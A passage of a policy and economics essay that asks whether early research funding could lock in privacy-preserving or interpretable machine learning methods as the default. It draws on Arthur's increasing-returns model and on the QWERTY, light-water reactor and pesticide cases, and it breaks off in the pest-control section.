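# Path dependence in machine learning: can early research investment make privacy-preserving or interpretable methods the lasting default?

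## The question and the argument for early investment

An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on the order of early events and not only on the merits of the options. In machine learning, path dependence would mean that some of today's standard methods are standard partly because people adopted them first. That possibility matters to anyone who wants other methods to become standard, such as methods that protect the privacy of people whose data a system learns from, or methods whose workings a person can follow. Since 2020, several researchers and policy analysts have urged governments to fund both. Could early funding make them the lasting default, the methods practitioners use unless they have a special reason not to? The answer depends partly on how technologies spread and partly on what practitioners give up by using these methods.

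### Machine learning, privacy and interpretability

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies computer systems that improve by processing data. Hwang (2020), in *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition*, uses the example of finding cats in photographs. People label a large number of pictures, and a learning algorithm infers rules from them that connect a cat's appearance with the label "cat". This process, called training, produces a piece of code, called the model, that can then find cats in pictures it has not processed before. To train a model, a developer needs data, a learning algorithm, computing power and people who know how to combine them.

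Most current systems use deep learning, in which data pass through many layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, states that most of the strongest general-purpose models now share one design, the transformer. A transformer has an "attention" mechanism that gives more influence to the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. A developer who has spent that much on one design has a strong reason not to risk switching to another. This is a reason to suspect path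 dependence, but it isn't proof, because the transformer may simply be the better design.

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. A benchmark that scores only accuracy also gives a model no credit for protecting people's data or being understandable, so a privacy-preserving or interpretable method with slightly lower accuracy looks worse.

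A privacy-preserving method lets people learn from data while limiting what anyone can find out about the individuals in it. Removing names is not enough. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Responsible Data Sharing Capacity throughout Government*, call the older "anonymization" methods inadequate, and Fortune (2018) explained that someone can, under certain circumstances, identify individuals even in aggregated data. Differential privacy adds enough randomness to put a mathematical bound on how much any one person's data can change the output. Apple was using it by 2018 for data from its customers' devices. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stay encrypted, so a hospital could send encrypted records to a machine it does not trust and get encrypted results back. In federated learning, many devices or sites train a shared model while the raw data stay where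 they are. Secure hardware keeps data hidden from the machine's own operator during the computation and can prove which software it runs.

An interpretable method gives people some understanding of why a model produces its outputs. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people lack this understanding by default because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. One approach is to build a model that is interpretable by design, which people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules that assigns points to a loan applicant. Another is an after-the-fact explanation, a separate account of a black-box model's output made once the model is trained. A third is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study a trained network's internals to try to work out how it computes its outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues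 describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. The gap is equally consistent with too little investment in understanding models and with understanding being the harder problem.

Privacy-preserving and interpretable methods usually reduce accuracy, add delay, or require more computation or engineering work. They also differ in what an adopter must give up. A bank that switches to a rule list must discard its black-box model, whereas a bank that wants after-the-fact explanations can keep the model and add a tool that produces them. Secure hardware is also closer to an addition, while differential privacy, when a developer uses it in training, changes how the model learns. Becoming the default is therefore harder for some of these methods than for others.

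### The calls for investment

Hwang's paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, was about competition between states. He thought authoritarian governments had three advantages in machine learning. They face fewer legal obstacles to gathering data, they can deploy systems without asking the public, and they have a strong motive to invest because the technology helps them watch and control people. He proposed that democracies respond by changing the technology so that it favours societies that keep their protections, rather than by loosening those protections. He called this a "terrain strategy".

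The strategy depends on being able to influence what the field works on. Hwang reasoned that progress on a problem depends in part on whether researchers decide to work on it, so whoever influences those decisions influences how the technology develops. As evidence he cited topics that had grown quickly in the years before 2020, including learning from very few examples and defending models against inputs altered to fool them. These cases show that research agendas change. They are weaker evidence that an outside funder can change them on purpose, and they are no evidence that engineers will adopt different methods because researchers publish on different topics.

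Hwang argued that the government should be a "gap filler", paying for work that private money does not adequately fund and otherwise leaving the market alone. He took the principle from Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report inspired the founding of the US National Science Foundation. Hwang named three areas for such spending: methods that need less data; research to counter the use of machine learning for social control; and work on interpretability, fairness (keeping systems from discriminating) and privacy. Without the third, he thought, democratic publics would have good reason to refuse the technology. He suggested research grants and public challenges for interpretability, and training materials to teach working engineers about interpretability, fairness and privacy.

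Hwang's argument about underinvestment is strongest for data-light methods. Companies such as Google and Facebook invest in machine learning largely because they already hold enormous datasets, so they have little reason to make data matter less. He concedes that work on interpretability, fairness and privacy was already receiving resources. Doctors' reluctance to rely on black boxes had pushed companies into interpretability research, and public criticism of IBM's face recognition had led IBM to release a more balanced set of training images. But Hwang found nobody organising this work toward a common political goal. That is a much smaller gap than a lack of funding, and it makes the extra effect of public money harder to establish.

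Hwang then comes close to the idea of a lasting default. If people hear that interpretability research has succeeded, they may come to expect transparency features "as a default", especially if the research has also removed the loss of performance. Companies used to meeting that expectation would have an advantage at home, and foreign companies would have to meet it to gain access to large democratic markets. This argument is conditional throughout, and it relies on sellers responding to buyers' demands. Hwang does not claim that the change would be permanent, and permanence is hard to reconcile with his premise that the field is malleable, since others could reverse the direction one government had set.

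In the same year, *Have Your Data and Use It Too* (Heston and Toner, 2020) made the narrower proposal that the United States should lead the world in privacy-preserving machine learning, because AI promised large economic gains and Americans feared what companies and agencies would do with their data. The memo, now worded for the Biden-Harris administration, recommends that the federal government fund research and development, find good uses for the techniques in its own agencies, and create frameworks and technical standards for wider deployment. Only the first of these is research funding. The second makes the government a customer and the third makes adoption easier for everyone else, so if the programme had worked as intended, it would have been hard to tell how much research had contributed. Five years later, Cummings and colleagues were still presenting differential privacy and related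 techniques to the US government as "a way forward", which suggests that the techniques were not yet routine there.

Barez, Friend and colleagues at Oxford make the most demanding version of this argument in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025). They argue that governments of every kind, including ones usually classed as liberal democracies, use machine learning for surveillance and information control, and that mainstream research pays too little attention to technical safeguards. They ask the main conferences to set aside tracks for safeguard research and funding agencies to create dedicated grants. They want explainability and privacy to become the "default expectation" for every large-scale system. In their judgement, public-sector systems at the time almost never shipped with safeguards switched on.

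To measure the neglect, Barez and colleagues searched the records of accepted papers at ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences, for a list of keywords, and plotted the share of papers that matched. Some keywords are specific, such as "differential privacy" and "concept bottleneck". Others, such as "attention head", "interpretable" and "backdoor attack", are loose enough that they would match papers with no protective purpose, while the search would miss safeguard papers that used other words. The result is a rough measure of what researchers write about. It does not measure deployment, and the paper lists the shortage of deployment data as one of the gaps to close.

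The same paper also contains grounds for scepticism. Its open problems include training transformers with billions of parameters (adjustable numbers, chiefly the weights) under differential privacy at an accuracy loss below 3 percent, and producing explanations for real-time content moderation in under 50 milliseconds. These targets suggest that privacy and interpretability still reduce accuracy or speed. Barez and colleagues also address the objection that the bottleneck is policy, not technology. They answer that regulators and courts need technical means to check whether a black-box system obeys the law. That is a fair defence of the research, but the law could still set the default while the research only makes it enforceable. In reply to another objection, they observe that running a model on one's own device makes privacy the default by design. Progress there comes from compressing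 models, so privacy could spread through work that many people fund for other reasons.

### The argument in six premises

None of these writers makes the full argument that early investment can create a lasting default, but their proposals contain most of its parts. The full argument is as follows.

1. In some technologies an early lead persists, even against rivals that are as good or better.
2. Machine learning techniques are such a case. Each further adopter makes a technique more attractive to the next, through learning, shared tools, scale or compatibility.
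3. Research funding and openness (publishing methods and code for anyone to use) can create the lead, for a technique that would not otherwise have had it.
4. The performance cost of privacy or interpretability is small enough, or the demand for it strong enough, for a push of realistic size to succeed.
5. The default outlasts the push. When the grants end, practitioners go on using the method.
6. Funders can pick the right method early, while the choice still makes a difference.

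The claim that early investment *can* produce a lasting default depends on the first five. The second implies the first, since if machine learning techniques behave this way, then some technologies do. They are listed separately because the evidence for them differs. The history of other industries supports the first, but a reader could accept all of that evidence and still doubt the second, reasoning that a team can replace software far more cheaply than a railway can change its gauge.

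Premises 3 and 4 trade off. With a large enough lead in tools and trained people, a method might become the default even if it performs noticeably worse, while a method that performs almost as well as its rivals might need hardly any lead. Showing that privacy or interpretability reduces performance is therefore not enough, because the outcome depends on how large the loss is relative to the early investment and to what buyers will accept.

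The argument goes beyond Hwang in premise 5, which requires that the field's choice of methods be easy to change when the funder arrives and hard to change by the time the funder leaves. That later state is called lock-in. Adopters keep choosing one technique because others have, even if a rival would serve them as well or better if it were as widely adopted. A method that survives only because it is legally required or permanently subsidized may be a good outcome, but it is not evidence for premise 5.

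The sixth premise matters only for the claim that funders *should* try. A government that locked in an inferior privacy method would show that early investment can set a lasting default, but it would also do harm. The truer the first five premises are, the greater the harm, because the mistake would be as hard to undo as a success. Waiting is risky too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers risk ineffective or harmful measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof. Research funders face much the same choice. Hwang named particular techniques in 2020, including homomorphic encryption and federated learning, so his list is one test of whether such choices can be made well.

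Someone who rejects premises 1, 2 and 5 can still favour the spending. If research makes private or interpretable methods cheaper, people who want them benefit whether or not anyone is locked in, and Hwang's recommendation depends on little more than that. But they lose the special reason for acting early, which is that a limited sum spent now would produce a result that lasts without further funding.

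## What path dependence and lock-in mean

In a path-dependent process, a few early accidents, such as who happened to need a tool first, can change which technique becomes the standard. The economic historian Paul David, who did much to bring the idea into economics, uses probability theory to define it in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000). By his definition, a process is path-dependent if the long-run odds of each outcome change with what has already happened.

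Later choices still matter under path dependence. In *The economics of path-dependence in industrial organization*, Antonelli (1997) describes small events as having lasting consequences that later action can modify to a limited extent. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, thinks path dependence in technology is probably strong but bounded. Policy can change the timing, order and details of what people invent, but the major paradigms tend to emerge eventually. If he is right, a funder is more likely to determine which privacy technique becomes standard than whether something like deep learning does.

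Path dependence in technology usually arises because adoption encourages further adoption, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. As people use a technology, they find faults and engineers fix them, so later versions are better. Compatibility can have the same effect. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which benefits more from a track gauge when more of the railways it connects to use that gauge. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive because engineers use the best dam sites first.

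A switching cost is what an existing user must spend in money, time and retraining to move to another technique. The notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995) includes the cost of obtaining, installing and learning the new technology. Switching costs hold back people who already use a technique, but increasing returns also influence people who have never used one, which matters a great deal for lock-in.

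In lock-in, people choose a technique because others have. David compares this to a region that a system can enter by itself but can leave only when something outside it, such as a new invention or law, changes the situation. A locked-in technique can therefore still be replaced.

### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed a model of how increasing returns could produce lock-in. He presented it in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and later published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The published article has more than 13,000 citations, according to Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

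Two new techniques, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, each when the old machine finally breaks down, so nobody can wait and watch. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each adopter knows exactly what both techniques offer at that moment, takes the better one and keeps it. Nobody owns either technique, so nobody can cut its price to win customers. In a slightly simplified form, the payoff from a technique is:

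*payoff = own preference + r × number of earlier adopters of that technique*

The number *r* measures the strength of increasing returns. The random order of arrival represents what Arthur called small events, meaning events too minor for an outside observer to know about in advance. Everyone in the model behaves rationally, so a bad outcome would not be the result of irrational choices.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each adopter values their favourite technique at 10 and the other at 8, and *r* is 0.1. The first adopter takes their favourite. If B later has 20 more adopters than A, B's bonus is larger by 0.1 × 20 = 2, which exactly cancels an A-lover's preference. We assume that an indifferent adopter stays with their favourite. At a lead of 21 the difference in the bonus is 2.1, so an A-lover takes B, as B-lovers already did. From then on every newcomer takes B, the lead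 grows with each of them, and the market has locked in.

Until one technique leads by 21, each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. A's chance of eventually winning from a lead of *x* is therefore the average of its chances from *x* + 1 and *x* − 1, which means the chance rises in equal steps as the lead grows. It is 0 when A trails by 21 and 1 when A leads by 21, so at any lead in between it is (*x* + 21)/42. From an even start, each technique wins half the time.

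Suppose a funder who wants A to win pays for 15 adoptions before the market opens. A's chance of winning rises to 36/42, or about 86 percent. Each adoption the funder buys adds 1/42, roughly 2.4 percentage points. The contest then takes 216 further adopters on average, compared with 441 from an even start. If A wins, newcomers choose it without payment.

The 86 percent depends on the two types being equally common. Arthur observes that with unequal numbers the tally drifts toward the more popular technique, and *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that restates the model, gives the formula for the odds. Applied to the same illustration, it yields these chances that the funded technique wins:

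| Lead the funder buys | Half of newcomers prefer the rival | 55% prefer the rival | 60% prefer the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 62% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 74% | 11% | 1% |
| 15 | 86% | 30% | 9% |
| 20 | 98% | 82% | 67% |

A lead that nearly decides the outcome when newcomers are evenly split helps much less when a modest majority prefers the rival. This puts a funder at a disadvantage if its method performs worse, because more newcomers will then probably start out preferring the rival. A large enough lead still works. With a lead of 21, the funded technique wins in every column because even newcomers who prefer the rival adopt it.

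The outcome also depends on the strength of increasing returns. If *r* is 0.05 instead of 0.1, adopters keep choosing the method they prefer until the rival leads by more than 40, and the funder's lead of 15 gives it a 68 percent chance of winning in an even contest. If *r* is 0.2, a lead of 11 is enough for lock-in, so the funder's lead of 15 has already secured it.

Without increasing returns, a funder could raise technique A's share for a while, but the effect would fade. If the number of earlier adopters makes no difference, each adopter picks the technique they prefer. When those preferences are evenly split, each technique's share approaches one half, whatever the first few adopters chose. With diminishing returns, newcomers avoid whichever technique is too far ahead, which pulls the market back toward an even split.

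In the model, the timing of funding also matters. Arthur advised a government with a clear favourite to support it from the outset, because after lock-in small subsidies to the loser achieve nothing and large ones may drive out the winner. In the illustration, however, a small subsidy can still have an effect just after lock-in. When A's lead has just reached 21, a payment of slightly more than 0.1 per adopter would bring the B-lovers back to B. At a lead of 100, it would take more than 8 to bring them back, and more than 12 to persuade the A-lovers to choose B.

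Arthur wrote that whether any part of the actual economy behaves like his model was still an empirical question. He also showed that his results hold under several changes to the model, such as having more than two techniques, but fail under others. One important failure occurs when increasing returns run out.

### When a lead is large enough

Suppose now that a technique is already the default and that all adopters would gain *g* more from its rival if both were equally widespread. Let *L* be the default's lead in adopters. A newcomer who takes the rival gains *g* but gives up the bonus that comes with the lead, which is *r × L*. So the newcomer stays with the default only while

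*r × L > g*

The worked example follows this rule. Once A leads, *g* is 2 for the B-lovers, so with *r* at 0.1 they take A only when its lead is above 20. When adopters differ in *g*, those with the largest *g* leave the leader first.

If the default is a privacy-preserving method and the rival is an ordinary one, *g* is roughly the performance an adopter would gain by switching, minus the value the adopter places on privacy. Privacy's benefits to society affect *g* only if law, customers or conscience make the adopter care about them.

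While the rule holds, every newcomer takes the default, so *L* increases by one each time and the bonus grows by *r*. A fixed gap therefore becomes less of a threat over time, but a growing gap can still overturn the default. For example, if the default leads by 51, its bonus is 5.1, and newcomers take it even though the rival is better by 2. If a discovery made elsewhere then improves the rival by another 4, *g* rises to 6 and newcomers start taking the rival. Each of them shrinks the lead and makes the rival more attractive, so the switch reinforces itself as the original lock-in did. If the discovery had come when the lead was 81, the bonus would have been 8.1 and the default would have survived. In the long run, the default is safe against a rival that improves by less than *r* for each new adopter, but loses to one that keeps improving faster than that.

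So far the bonus has grown without limit, which is the least realistic part of the model. The thousandth user of a software library probably finds fewer faults than the tenth. Suppose instead that the bonus stops growing once a technique has 50 adopters. With *r* at 0.1, the bonus can then never exceed 5, so a rival that is better by more than 5 wins against any lead. A rival that reaches 50 adopters, perhaps among people with special reasons to use it, also gets the full bonus. It then needs to be only slightly better than the default to win, however many more adopters the default has.

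A ceiling also makes lock-in less likely in the first place. From an even start, it takes hundreds of adopters on average before one technique leads by 21, and by then both would usually have passed 50 adopters. The A-lovers and B-lovers would each keep choosing the technique they prefer. Arthur concludes more generally that two technologies can share the market when returns level off. Finding some increasing returns in machine learning is therefore not enough to support the early-investment argument. The returns must still be growing at the scale at which the techniques compete, or the ceiling must be high relative to *g*.

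### Lock-in, persistence, sunk cost and merit

An observer can see that a technique has lasted for decades, but lock-in is only one possible explanation. Perhaps nobody has built a rival, the law requires the technique, or people haven't reconsidered the choice for a while.

A technique can also stay dominant on merit. If adopters would choose it even without a lead, *g* is negative and the lead doesn't explain their choice. Lock-in requires *g* to be zero or more and the bonus to be large enough to outweigh it. Merit and lock-in are easy to confuse because a popular technique is better to use once people have fixed its faults and written its manuals. Arthur warned against explaining a winner by its innate superiority when that superiority may be a product of adoption. The fair comparison is between the techniques at equal adoption, which is hard to make when one has had thirty years of engineering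 and the other has only a few prototypes.

Sunk cost is a third explanation. A factory that has already paid for a machine will sensibly keep it as long as running it costs less than buying and running a better one. But this reasoning applies only to the machine's owner, and only until the machine wears out. The adopters in Arthur's model have just lost their old machines, so they have no sunk costs and no cost of switching between the new techniques, yet the market still locks in. Newcomers help tell the two explanations apart, because sunk cost can't explain why a start-up with no existing code would pick the old technique. For an established user, the rule must also include the switching cost, so moving is worthwhile only if the gap exceeds the bonus and the switching cost combined.

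Lock-in can occur without path dependence. Suppose that all adopters are alike and that the first would get 10 from A and only 4 from B. Both payoffs rise with adoption, but B's rises faster. The first adopter chooses A, the next has even more reason to, and nobody ever adopts B. Changing the order of adopters wouldn't change this, so the outcome isn't path-dependent, yet after enough adoptions everyone would have been better off with B. A funder who wanted B would have to pay people to act against their immediate interest until B's payoff caught up.

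### Is lock-in a mistake?

That last example, from Arthur's 1989 article, became his critics' main example. Liebowitz and Margolis argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that economists were using one name for three different things.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, someone who started parting their hair on the left keeps doing so, and parting it on the right would have been no better. In second-degree path dependence, people regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it. In third-degree path dependence, the outcome is worse than a feasible alternative, and people either had the information to recognise this at the time or have it now and still don't switch. Liebowitz and Margolis count only this third kind as a market failure, because the error is avoidable. They complain that writers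 demonstrate the first two kinds, which are very common, and then let readers assume the third.

They also think the third kind is rare, because an avoidable error is an opportunity for profit. If people know that B will be better once enough of them use it, they can expect one another to choose B. If early adopters would lose by going first, whoever owns B can pay them and recover the money from later adopters. They illustrate this by treating Arthur's payoffs as the gains to firms that settle at one of two sites. With 100 firms, they calculate, the owner of the better site could profitably spend up to 2,090 to attract them, and the owner of the worse site up to 1,450. Patents and copyrights can play the same role for technologies as land ownership does for sites. A laboratory experiment fits their view. In a passage reproduced in Klein (2009), *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*,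 the experimenters report that players never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty rounds, even when it had a substantial head start.

Both escape routes have gaps. A shared expectation of either A or B is stable, and adopters can't infer from the payoffs which one the others expect. Arthur found that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in more likely. The ownership argument applies only to techniques that have an owner, and Arthur explicitly limited his model to techniques that are open to all. A published learning algorithm that anyone may use fits his model better than it fits the ownership argument, although a large company may still find it worthwhile to promote one.

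David objected to the classification. He argued that path dependence is a property of a process, and that sorting outcomes by efficiency doesn't separate path-dependent processes from others. He also thought the third degree was rare by definition, because if everybody knows they would gain from a move after paying every cost of arranging it, they move. The interesting losses are those that people might once have avoided at little expense but can no longer profitably undo. People also rarely let a bad standard become a disaster, because they patch it as they go. The repairs to old software before the year 2000 looked like productive work, but David would count some of that spending as a delayed cost of earlier decisions.

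Arthur was less willing to set efficiency aside. *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013), a hostile blog post, quotes a 2012 comment in which he said the correct question was whether markets can lock in to inferior outcomes. It also quotes Douglas Puffert, once David's research assistant, who thought that critics and proponents often failed to address each other's arguments because market failure was the critics' main concern and had never been the proponents'. That seems right about David, but Arthur's comment shows that the proponents didn't all agree about what they were defending.

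Much of this dispute doesn't affect the claim that early investment *can* create a lasting default. A funder who tips the balance between two equally good techniques relies only on first-degree path dependence, which Liebowitz and Margolis accept as common. Their objection matters for whether a funder *should* act, because it requires the funder to name a better outcome that is feasible and that private parties would miss. This may be easier for privacy than for most things, because part of the benefit goes to people whose records are in the data, and they usually don't choose the method and can't easily pay those who do.

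David wanted governments to keep options open for longer than markets would, and to pay for better information before anyone makes a commitment that is hard to reverse. Funding research on several privacy techniques fits this advice, but pushing one of them into an early lead would be picking a winner, which he opposed.

### A test of lock-in

A technique should count as locked in by early support only if it remains the default after the support ends, despite a viable rival. A rival is viable if newcomers could choose it and it would serve them at least as well if it were as widely adopted.

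The first condition concerns what people use in new projects, so neither a large number of published papers nor heavy use in one niche satisfies it. The second requires that grants, subsidies and legal mandates have ended, and that enough time has passed for people who were never affected by them to make their own choices. If use of the default then collapses, its adoption had depended on continued support.

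The third condition is the hardest to check, because a rival that lost early may never have been developed enough to show how good it could be. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that nobody can refute the claim that an abandoned technique would be better by now if people had worked on it, since we can't rerun history to check. In a 2005 exchange that the same blog post reproduces, the economist Brad DeLong argued that a market has failed at gathering information if it has gone a century without finding out which of two standards is better. He has a point about markets, but not knowing how good the rival could have been still isn't evidence of lock-in.

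Researchers can partly get around the problem by giving both techniques the same effort on the same task and comparing the results. They can also look at adopters who gain little from other people's choices, such as a company large enough to write all its own tools. For such a company *r* is close to zero, so its choice mostly reflects *g*. If such companies choose the rival while everyone else stays with the default, lock-in is a reasonable explanation. If they choose the default too, it is probably winning on merit.

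## What the historical cases show

Economists have argued over the typewriter keyboard more than any other supposed case of lock-in. It is also one of the few cases in which people have trained similar workers on both the winning and losing technologies and measured the results.

### The typewriter keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the standard QWERTY keyboard layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer. The metal arms carrying the letters in his machine jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys by trial and error until the arms jammed less. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished the layout, but the machine sold badly. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned perhaps 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rivals soon appeared, including two without type arms, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer. The "Ideal"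 keyboard on these two machines had ten letters in its home row that could spell over 70 percent of English words.

David argued that QWERTY's small lead grew because of touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington machines. Offices wanted typewriters that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Retraining a typist was expensive, while rearranging a keyboard was getting cheaper, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without type arms began to offer QWERTY as an option. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early and "on the wrong system".

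Most of the evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system comes from a later rival, the layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They described their search for the Navy report in *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in Reason. After many libraries failed to find the report, they located a copy held by a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in a Vermont farmhouse.

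In the 1944 Navy study, 14 typists spent 83 hours learning Dvorak and went from 32 to 56 words per minute, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 typists took extra training on QWERTY and gained 28 percent. The report doesn't explain how the Navy chose the QWERTY group or give its members' aptitude scores. For Dvorak, it compares the first test with the last, but for QWERTY it compares the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which counts some of the early progress as starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests by itself cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent on the keyboard and was then the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. A later investigator reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

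That investigator, Earle Strong, ran a study for the US government in 1956. Ten government typists practised on Dvorak for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old speeds. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, who improved faster. Strong advised the government to give its typists more QWERTY training instead. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out awkward facts about Strong. Even if he was scrupulous, the groups were very small, and his QWERTY typists were practising a familiar skill while the others had just spent more than 100 hours learning a new one.

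Strong's study can help an employer decide whether to retrain its staff, but testing for lock-in requires people who have never typed. Time reported that children at the University of Chicago's school learned to type twice as fast on the Dvorak keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis object that Dvorak's own studies compared pupils there with students at ordinary high schools, who differed in age and ability and took different tests. That leaves little good evidence about beginners. For experienced typists, the keyboard's advantage seems small. At Western Electric in 1973, six typists were 2.6 percent faster after 104 hours of retraining, and some of that gain may have come from the practice.

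The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not switched to Dvorak if it was so much better. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called this test circular because it assumes that markets correct any failure they produce. He had also argued in 1985 that employers might not retrain typists because a typist can take the new skill to another firm. This would be a good answer if retraining took years to pay off, but with the Navy's figure of ten days, the typist would only have to stay for a few weeks. McCloskey's question is therefore a strong objection to the Navy's figure, but a much weaker one to a modest advantage for Dvorak.

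Liebowitz and Margolis also found that QWERTY had faced real competition. Typing contests were common in the late 1880s, and machines with other layouts did well in them. In Brooklyn in 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words per minute for five minutes on one such machine, a Caligraph. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that these rivals couldn't surpass QWERTY. But if the rivals were about as fast, speed doesn't explain why QWERTY displaced them, whereas a small lead in trained typists could. The contests weaken David's claim that the market chose badly, but not his claim that history decided the choice.

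Two later papers defend the layout's origins. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, a 2011 paper from the University of Strathclyde, finds that its designers came about as close as they could have in 1873 to the best solution to a temporary problem. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that foreign variants such as the French AZERTY were efficient adaptations to local needs. Neither finding explains why the layout survived once typewriters stopped jamming. Premise 1 requires only that an early lead can persist against equally good rivals, and on the present evidence QWERTY is probably an example.

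### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power fits the early-investment argument more closely, because governments paid for the early lead. A power reactor heats water with energy from splitting uranium atoms. Most designs need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms, and a coolant to carry the heat away. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both, but it absorbs so many neutrons that they need enriched uranium. Gas-graphite reactors use graphite as the moderator and a gas as the coolant, while heavy-water reactors use water made with a heavier form of hydrogen. Both can run on natural uranium.

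Light-water reactors dominate the world nuclear power market even though many engineers considered them inferior. The economist Robin Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), attributes this largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early for submarines and developed it heavily. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Operators could refuel gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors while they were running, which made them suitable for producing plutonium for weapons, and governments had already paid for them for that purpose.

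Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's propulsion programme, strongly favoured pressurised water reactors, a type of light-water reactor. The main alternative, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, had better characteristics on paper but proved unreliable in the submarine USS *Seawolf*. Pressurised water made sense for submarines, where fuel efficiency and waste mattered less than they do to a power company over forty years.

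The Navy's reactor then became the basis for civilian power. The first large American plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, used a type of reactor that Westinghouse was building for submarines, as Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* recounts. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of nuclear development, also offered companies money and research support for demonstration plants of several designs, but light water already had working reactors and engineers who had built them. From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete light-water plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, hoping for profitable orders later. American utilities eventually ordered 218 nuclear plants, according to *History of Technology Policy* (1995).

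Each light-water plant made the next order more attractive, because operators learned to keep reactors running for more of the year, suppliers could spread their fixed costs, and regulators became familiar with the design. Public money started this process by funding research and, beyond that, buying reactors that crews operated every day. Private companies then added a large subsidy of their own. This support was larger than a research grant programme and different in kind, so light water is limited evidence for what grants alone can achieve.

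Other countries provide a rough comparison. Britain and France built gas-graphite reactors first, with strong government support. France abandoned them for light-water reactors in 1969, and Britain's newest operating plant, Sizewell B, also uses a light-water reactor. Canada developed heavy-water reactors and has kept them. Gas-graphite's early lead in France did not last, partly because French companies could license an American design that already had more experience behind it. Similarly, a technique that gains a lead in one country through research funding may still lose to one with a larger lead elsewhere.

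It is harder to establish whether light water was really inferior. *Pressuring light water* attributes the design's inefficient fuel use and poor waste characteristics to path dependence. But cost and reliability also matter, and gas-cooled reactors have a mixed record on both. Dungeness B, an advanced gas-cooled plant that Britain ordered in 1965, did not produce electricity until 1983. Heavy water is a more convincing rival because Canadian utilities have run it successfully for decades, although there are far fewer such reactors to learn from. It is plausible, though nobody can show it, that heavy water would have served many buyers at least as well if it had been as widely adopted.

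David's 1999 paper says a case for path dependence must show that several paths were feasible, that each would have been stable once taken, and that the choice among them was either unintended or made by someone who gave little weight to the consequences that matter now. Light-water reactors fit this well, because the Navy was choosing an engine for submarines. Since their effect on civilian power was accidental, they show that public spending can set a civilian standard by accident, but not that a funder can do so on purpose.

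The engineers of the 1950s didn't know which design would be best for power stations, so if choosing light water was a mistake, it was of the second degree in Liebowitz and Margolis's classification, meaning regrettable but reasonable at the time. The choice is difficult to reverse now because regulatory frameworks developed alongside light water. In *Pressuring light water*, John Lindberg describes the American system in particular as so prescriptive that other designs face formidable barriers. He thinks a crisis of confidence in light water would more likely end nuclear construction than help a rival, and suggests that new designs begin in niches such as industrial heat or waste management. Because the rules still favour light water, its survival doesn't clearly show that a default can outlast official support.

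### Pest control and early cars

After the Second World War, farmers took up synthetic insecticides such as DDT because they were cheap and worked at once. The alternative, integrated pest management, combines monitoring, natural predators and careful timing of crops with limited spraying. Cowan and Gunby (1996), in *Sprayed to Death*, argue that chemical control stayed dominant partly because each farmer's choice affects the neighbours. Insecticide drifts into neighbouring fields and kills the predators there. A farmer who is the only one to stop spraying may therefore lose the crop, even if all the farmers in the area would do better by stopping together.

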